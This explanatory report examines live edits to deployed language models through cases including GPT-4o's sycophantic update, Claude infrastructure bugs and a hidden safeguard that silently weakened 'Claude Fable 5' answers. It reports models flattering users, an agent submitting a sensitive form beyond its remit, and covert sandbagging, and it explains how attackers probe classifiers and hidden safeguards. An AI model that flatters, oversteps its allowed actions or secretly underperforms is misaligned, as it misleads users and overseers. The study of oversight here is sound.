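On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several training changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

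Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against good scores. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

A bigger A/B test might not have helped, because it would still have measured approval, which was part of what had gone wrong: people often like flattery. A team releasing a politeness or empathy vector could make the same mistake if it relied on user ratings. OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behavior can block a release even when the A/B results are good.

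In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of Anthropic's Claude models. One sent requests to the wrong servers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, and that a routine load-balancing change later made it much worse. It peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The other two were a compiler bug and a server misconfiguration that corrupted output.

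Anthropic already tried changes on small canary groups, but its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting. The company said this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*). A test that scores only the final answer would miss an error the model later corrected.

The case most like an inference-time edit came in April 2026, when Anthropic tried to make its coding tool, Claude Code, less wordy by adding an instruction that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. After the release, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models,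 and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. A brevity vector could plausibly do similar damage, and switching off each edit in turn and scoring the difference would help to find it.

Two other changes had already made Claude Code worse. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, a trade-off that users turned out to dislike. The other was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. The model kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle.

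### How long the faults lasted

The dates come from the companies' own accounts, including Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The period for GPT-4o ends at the start of the rollback.

| Change | Period live | Days | What helped expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | April 24–28, 2025 | 4 | Early usage data and user feedback |
| Claude Sonnet 4 routing bug | August 5–September 4, 2025 | 30 | User reports |
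| Bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 | August 26–September 5, 2025 | 10 | User reports |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | March 4–April 7, 2026 | 34 | User feedback |
| Repeated deletion of old reasoning | March 26–April 10, 2026 | 15 | User reports |
| Brevity instruction | April 16–20, 2026 | 4 | A broader set of evaluations |

These periods include the time needed for a fix, so the companies detected the faults somewhat sooner. Even so, four of the six faults lasted ten days or more, and these companies had far more users and engineers than most teams that edit open models.

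User reports were valuable but hard to interpret. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 and at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and an AMD executive called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). In the 2025 incident, privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

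### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a change in a model's behavior over time. To detect it, software tracks simple measures of the live answers, such as length, refusal rate and the share of valid JSON, and raises an alarm when one moves further than chance would explain. If a service normally refuses 2% of requests, the standard error for a day with 10,000 requests is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{10{,}000}} = 0.14 \text{ percentage points}$$

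With one day of data, an alarm set three standard errors above normal goes off at 2.42%, so a rise to 2.2% would usually not trigger it. With ten days of data, the threshold falls to 2.13%, and the same rise would probably trigger the alarm. A team therefore needs a short window to catch sudden failures and a long one to catch small changes.

When a deployed model's behavior changes, the cause is often unclear. Chishti and colleagues cite a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. A customer who sees such a drop can't tell whether the provider changed the weights, the safety rules or the servers, and some variation is random.

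A team that makes its own edits can avoid much of this confusion by recording which edits were active for each answer, their strengths and the model version, then comparing complaints and refusals with and without each edit. It can also leave a small random group of eligible requests unedited after the full release. If refusals rise only in the edited group, the edit is the likely cause, whereas an equal rise in both groups probably means that the users' requests or the server have changed. For a narrow edit, these comparisons should again use only the requests that trigger it.

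### What a rollback cannot undo

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt, which quickly reduced the model's sycophancy. On Monday it started the full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

Turning off a steering vector can be much quicker, since a flag can disable it starting with the next token. But the server may still hold cached keys and values computed with the vector, and open conversations still contain the edited model's answers, which the unedited model may imitate. A complete rollback clears the affected caches and, if the fault is serious, also ends those conversations or removes the bad answers.

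Rolling back an edit doesn't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophancy incident, so even a few days of bad advice could affect many decisions.

Agents can also cause harm directly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic did not attribute the action to an edit, and judged the real-world impact of this and similar cases minimal. But if an edit caused such an action, switching off the edit would not undo the submission. During a canary release, an edited agent should therefore need a person's approval before it sends a message, spends money or deletes data.

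## When an edit needs a new safety assessment, and who is told

Canary releases and user reports work only if somebody notices that an edit has gone wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model with a safeguard that it hid from users, then replaced the safeguard within days after protests. The case raises the questions of whom to tell about an edit to a live model and when earlier safety tests stop applying.

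### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. Mythos 5 is for a few vetted partners, while Fable 5 is for the general public and has extra safeguards. When Fable 5 launched on June 9, classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's output). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those requests, and users saw a notice.

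A fourth safeguard covered "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage from the 319-page card. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make it less effective through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The launch announcement described the three visible safeguards but not this one (*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, 2026).

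Anthropic said it worried that Claude could speed up other AI developers whose models pose similar risks but have weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, and a technical limit would also slow down people who ignored the terms.

Researchers objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected several of their complaints in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked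 why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for biology. He saw the difference as a sign that the company was protecting its market position.

Anthropic backed down late on June 10, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

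The company revised the system card on June 11 and listed the changes in a changelog. In Claude's apps, a flagged request now goes to the latest Opus model and the user sees which model answered. In the main developer interface, the server blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the developer has chosen automatic fallback.

### Was it ever a steering vector?

The card does not establish that Anthropic steered Fable 5 for its users. The words "such as" introduce examples, and the revised card describes the first version only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Anthropic may have used steering vectors for a day or two, or not at all.

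Steering is the only one of the three methods that is strictly an inference-time edit. Prompt modification changes the model's input, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights. The difference hardly matters to a user, since any of the three could weaken an answer without a visible sign.

Anthropic did report that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in running copies of Mythos 5. It then tracked apparent distress through the model's outward behavior and probes on its activations, and found no increase in the launched version compared with the model without the safeguard. This properly compared the modified and unmodified models, but only on apparent distress.

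Anthropic also forecast that the safeguard would have "minimal behavioral impact" beyond the intended loss of effectiveness. The passage included no measurements to support this, and it omitted the size of the intended loss and the classifier's error rate.

### Requests flagged by mistake

The 0.03% estimate measures how often the safeguard acts, not how often it acts on the wrong request, an objection mkotlikov raises in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, of which 200 concern frontier LLM development. If the classifier flags 300 requests, including 180 of those 200, the other 120 are mistakes. These mistakes affect 0.012% of harmless requests but make up 40% of the requests that get a weakened answer.

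The safeguard might also affect a few customers much more than average. If the affected organizations together sent 0.1% of all traffic, it would weaken responses to about 30% of their requests. They are probably larger customers than average, which would lower that share, but it could still be hundreds of times the share across all traffic.

Users cannot report mistakes they cannot see. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that complaints about visible refusals had helped Anthropic make its earlier classifiers more precise, and that hiding Fable 5's safeguard would cut off this feedback. Hiding it would also let its scope grow without outsiders noticing. A hidden edit can also harm people whose requests it never changes. Some people working on AI safety hesitated to use Fable 5 at all because they could not tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard.

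Mistakes are easier to catch when users can see them. Understanding AI found that on June 10, the question "What is protein?" was enough to move a user from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, though the same question soon got a normal answer. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the math in a machine-learning paper. The commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice, because the answer was good enough.

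In a statement reproduced by frb1 in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic told users how to report a wrongly flagged request. It also warned that the visible version would make more mistakes at first, because the classifier has to flag a wider range of requests when people can probe it. This would affect more requests, but users would know when theirs were affected.

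A hidden edit also makes other people's regression tests unreliable. A company that runs a fixed set of tests on Fable 5 might see its scores fall on a few prompts and blame its own software. If requests visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 instead, the company can exclude those answers and compare the rest.

### Which tests covered the modified model

Most of Anthropic's alignment assessment used Mythos 5 without added safeguards. The main automated audit ran about 2,900 investigations in which another model tried to draw out bad behavior. A smaller audit of about 440 investigations used Fable 5 with its misuse classifiers on. It covered only attempts at misuse, and at least one request fell back to Opus in over half of the transcripts.

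Those fallbacks are no evidence about the hidden safeguard, because it kept requests on Fable 5. Anthropic's description of the smaller audit does not mention whether that safeguard was active. The first version of the card included a footnote about the alignment of models with the safeguard, but Anthropic removed it on June 11 as no longer relevant. The company had evidently considered the question, but the current card does not include its conclusion.

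If the safeguard used steering, the expectation that side effects would be minimal needed careful testing, because even some control vectors had changed how often Mythos 5 misbehaved.

The visible fallback is easier to assess because it hands a flagged request to a model that Anthropic has already tested. Its cost is also measurable. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic reports these scores:

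| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with fallback in 20.9% of attempts | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 still need to be tested together, because Opus 4.8 may take over a task that Fable 5 has half finished. Testing each model separately would not reveal a fault in the handover.

### When secrecy helps

Secrecy can make a safeguard harder to evade. Some automated attacks send many versions of a prompt and keep the ones that get past the classifier. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes boundary-point jailbreaking, an attack from the UK's AI Security Institute that found prompts that worked across many requests. Such an attack gets a clear signal after every attempt if users are told when the classifier flags a request, but a much weaker one if the safeguard silently makes the answer slightly worse.

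Suppose a hidden safeguard lowers the success rate on a coding task from 60% to 40%. An attacker could test whether a disguised wording escapes it by running the task with both the plain and the disguised wording. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 95 attempts with each wording, or 190 in all, instead of one request.

A rival AI company could have the resources to do that, but a student or a small research group probably would not. One commenter on the same post argued that hidden limits therefore mostly catch ordinary users. Another replied that even a skilled attacker may struggle to recognize a weakened answer without having seen the full-strength model. Both points seem right. Secrecy makes an attack harder without preventing it, and users the classifier flags by mistake get weaker answers without being told.

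Anthropic used visible limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons, although hidden limits should be even more useful there if they resist attacks better. Anthropic explained its choice to hide other limits mainly by speed and narrow targeting, so its statement does not show that secrecy was essential.

A provider can keep the classifier's details secret while publishing the safeguard's purpose, the kinds of requests it affects and its measured side effects. It could also wait some days before telling users that it had limited an answer. The delay would slow automated probing, and users could still appeal, but the notice would come too late for anyone who had already relied on the answer.

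### Specifications for the whole system

AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. The research organization Forethought argues that an edit applied after training can undo this. Claude's constitution asks Claude to help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging". Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. The hidden safeguard described in Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* plausibly pushed the model in the opposite direction, even though the constitution stayed the same.

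A company could use the same method to make an honest model less honest on sensitive questions, or to make an impartial one favor a particular government, for a few selected users. Governments could press companies to make such edits, which would be much easier to hide than changes to the training goals.

Forethought proposes two remedies. A company could promise not to use undisclosed edits that alter answers under certain conditions, and prominently disclose any conditional edits it does use. Employees who found a hidden one could then reasonably report it as a breach. Alternatively, the company could publish a "system spec" that applies to everything that shapes an answer, including classifiers, added instructions and steering vectors.

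The system spec seems stronger than the promise of prominent disclosure. Anthropic disclosed its safeguard in an inconspicuous place, so whether it broke such a promise would depend on what counts as prominent. The promise also covers only conditional edits. It would not apply to a steering vector that made every answer a little more flattering, but that vector would still breach a system spec that ruled out flattery.

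Outsiders would have trouble checking either one. Forethought compares the protection to that of existing model specifications, which it calls rather weak, and expects independent verification to eventually replace voluntary promises.

Until then, a company that discloses an edit may fare worse than one that stays silent. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the card with earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It lists the covert safeguard among a few choices that appear specific to Anthropic. Because the comparison covers only what companies wrote down, it would have missed any hidden edit that another company used but never mentioned.

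### When an edited model counts as a new one

Rules about model changes need a threshold for requiring a new safety assessment, because nobody could repeat a full assessment every time an operator adjusts a steering vector. Whether an edit requires a new assessment depends largely on the threshold's wording.

| Rule | What triggers a new report or review | Would it cover a steering vector? |
|---|---|---|
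| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A model "significantly more capable" than those with published risk analyses | Only if the vector greatly raised capability |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | A new or substantially modified frontier model | It depends largely on the developer's criteria |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Reason to think that the case for the model's safety no longer holds | Yes, if its effect on risk were large enough |
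| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules on AI in medical devices | A significant change outside an approved plan | Possibly, if the model is part of a medical device |

The Responsible Scaling Policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk analysis when a new model passes the policy's threshold, and Anthropic may also publish one voluntarily. A threshold based on capability alone misses most of the side effects that matter for safety. For example, Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector made models more dangerous without making them more capable.

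SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, and the law sets no numerical limit. One developer could therefore count a steering vector that weakens refusals as a substantial modification, while another could count only further training.

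The EU code fits inference-time edits better because it is based on effects. Companies that sign it agree to update their safety report if they have reason to believe that the justification for accepting the model's risks has been seriously undermined. A material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies can be such a reason, whether or not it comes from training. But the code is voluntary, and a vector with small effects would not trigger an update.

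SB 53 and this part of the EU code also apply only to very large models. Neither would normally cover a company that steers an open model with 8 billion parameters, like many of the models in the published experiments.

If only a change to the weights required a new safety assessment, a developer could easily avoid one by adding a steering vector instead of making the equivalent change to a layer's bias. Models with the same weights can also behave differently, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do when answering questions about cybersecurity.

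Whether an edit needs a new safety assessment depends on whether it could change a result that the last assessment relied on. For example, if the assessment relied on the model refusing harmful requests, the team has to test refusals again with the edit on. If a strict gate limits the edit to certain requests, only those need retesting. A short public note about the edit may be enough if the important results hold, but if one fails, the earlier assessment no longer describes the model that people are using.

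### Agreeing on changes in advance

The maker of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and if the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. This last part, the impact assessment, compares the device with and without each change and considers how the changes affect one another.

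A plan for a brevity vector could fix the model version, layer and maximum strength. It could require valid JSON in at least 99% of answers and allow no statistically clear rise in harmful answers. Lowering the strength would then require only the agreed tests. A new vector, a higher strength or a second simultaneous edit would need a fresh assessment, because each could produce side effects that the plan does not cover.

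The plan should also name who is told about each change. Users need to know if an edit can make their answers less useful, and companies that build on the model need the date and version so they can rerun their own tests. An independent auditor could see the classifier's rules without making them public. For the Fable 5 safeguard, such a plan would have required Anthropic to state, before the safeguard affected any user, how much weaker the answers could become and how many wrongly flagged requests it would tolerate.
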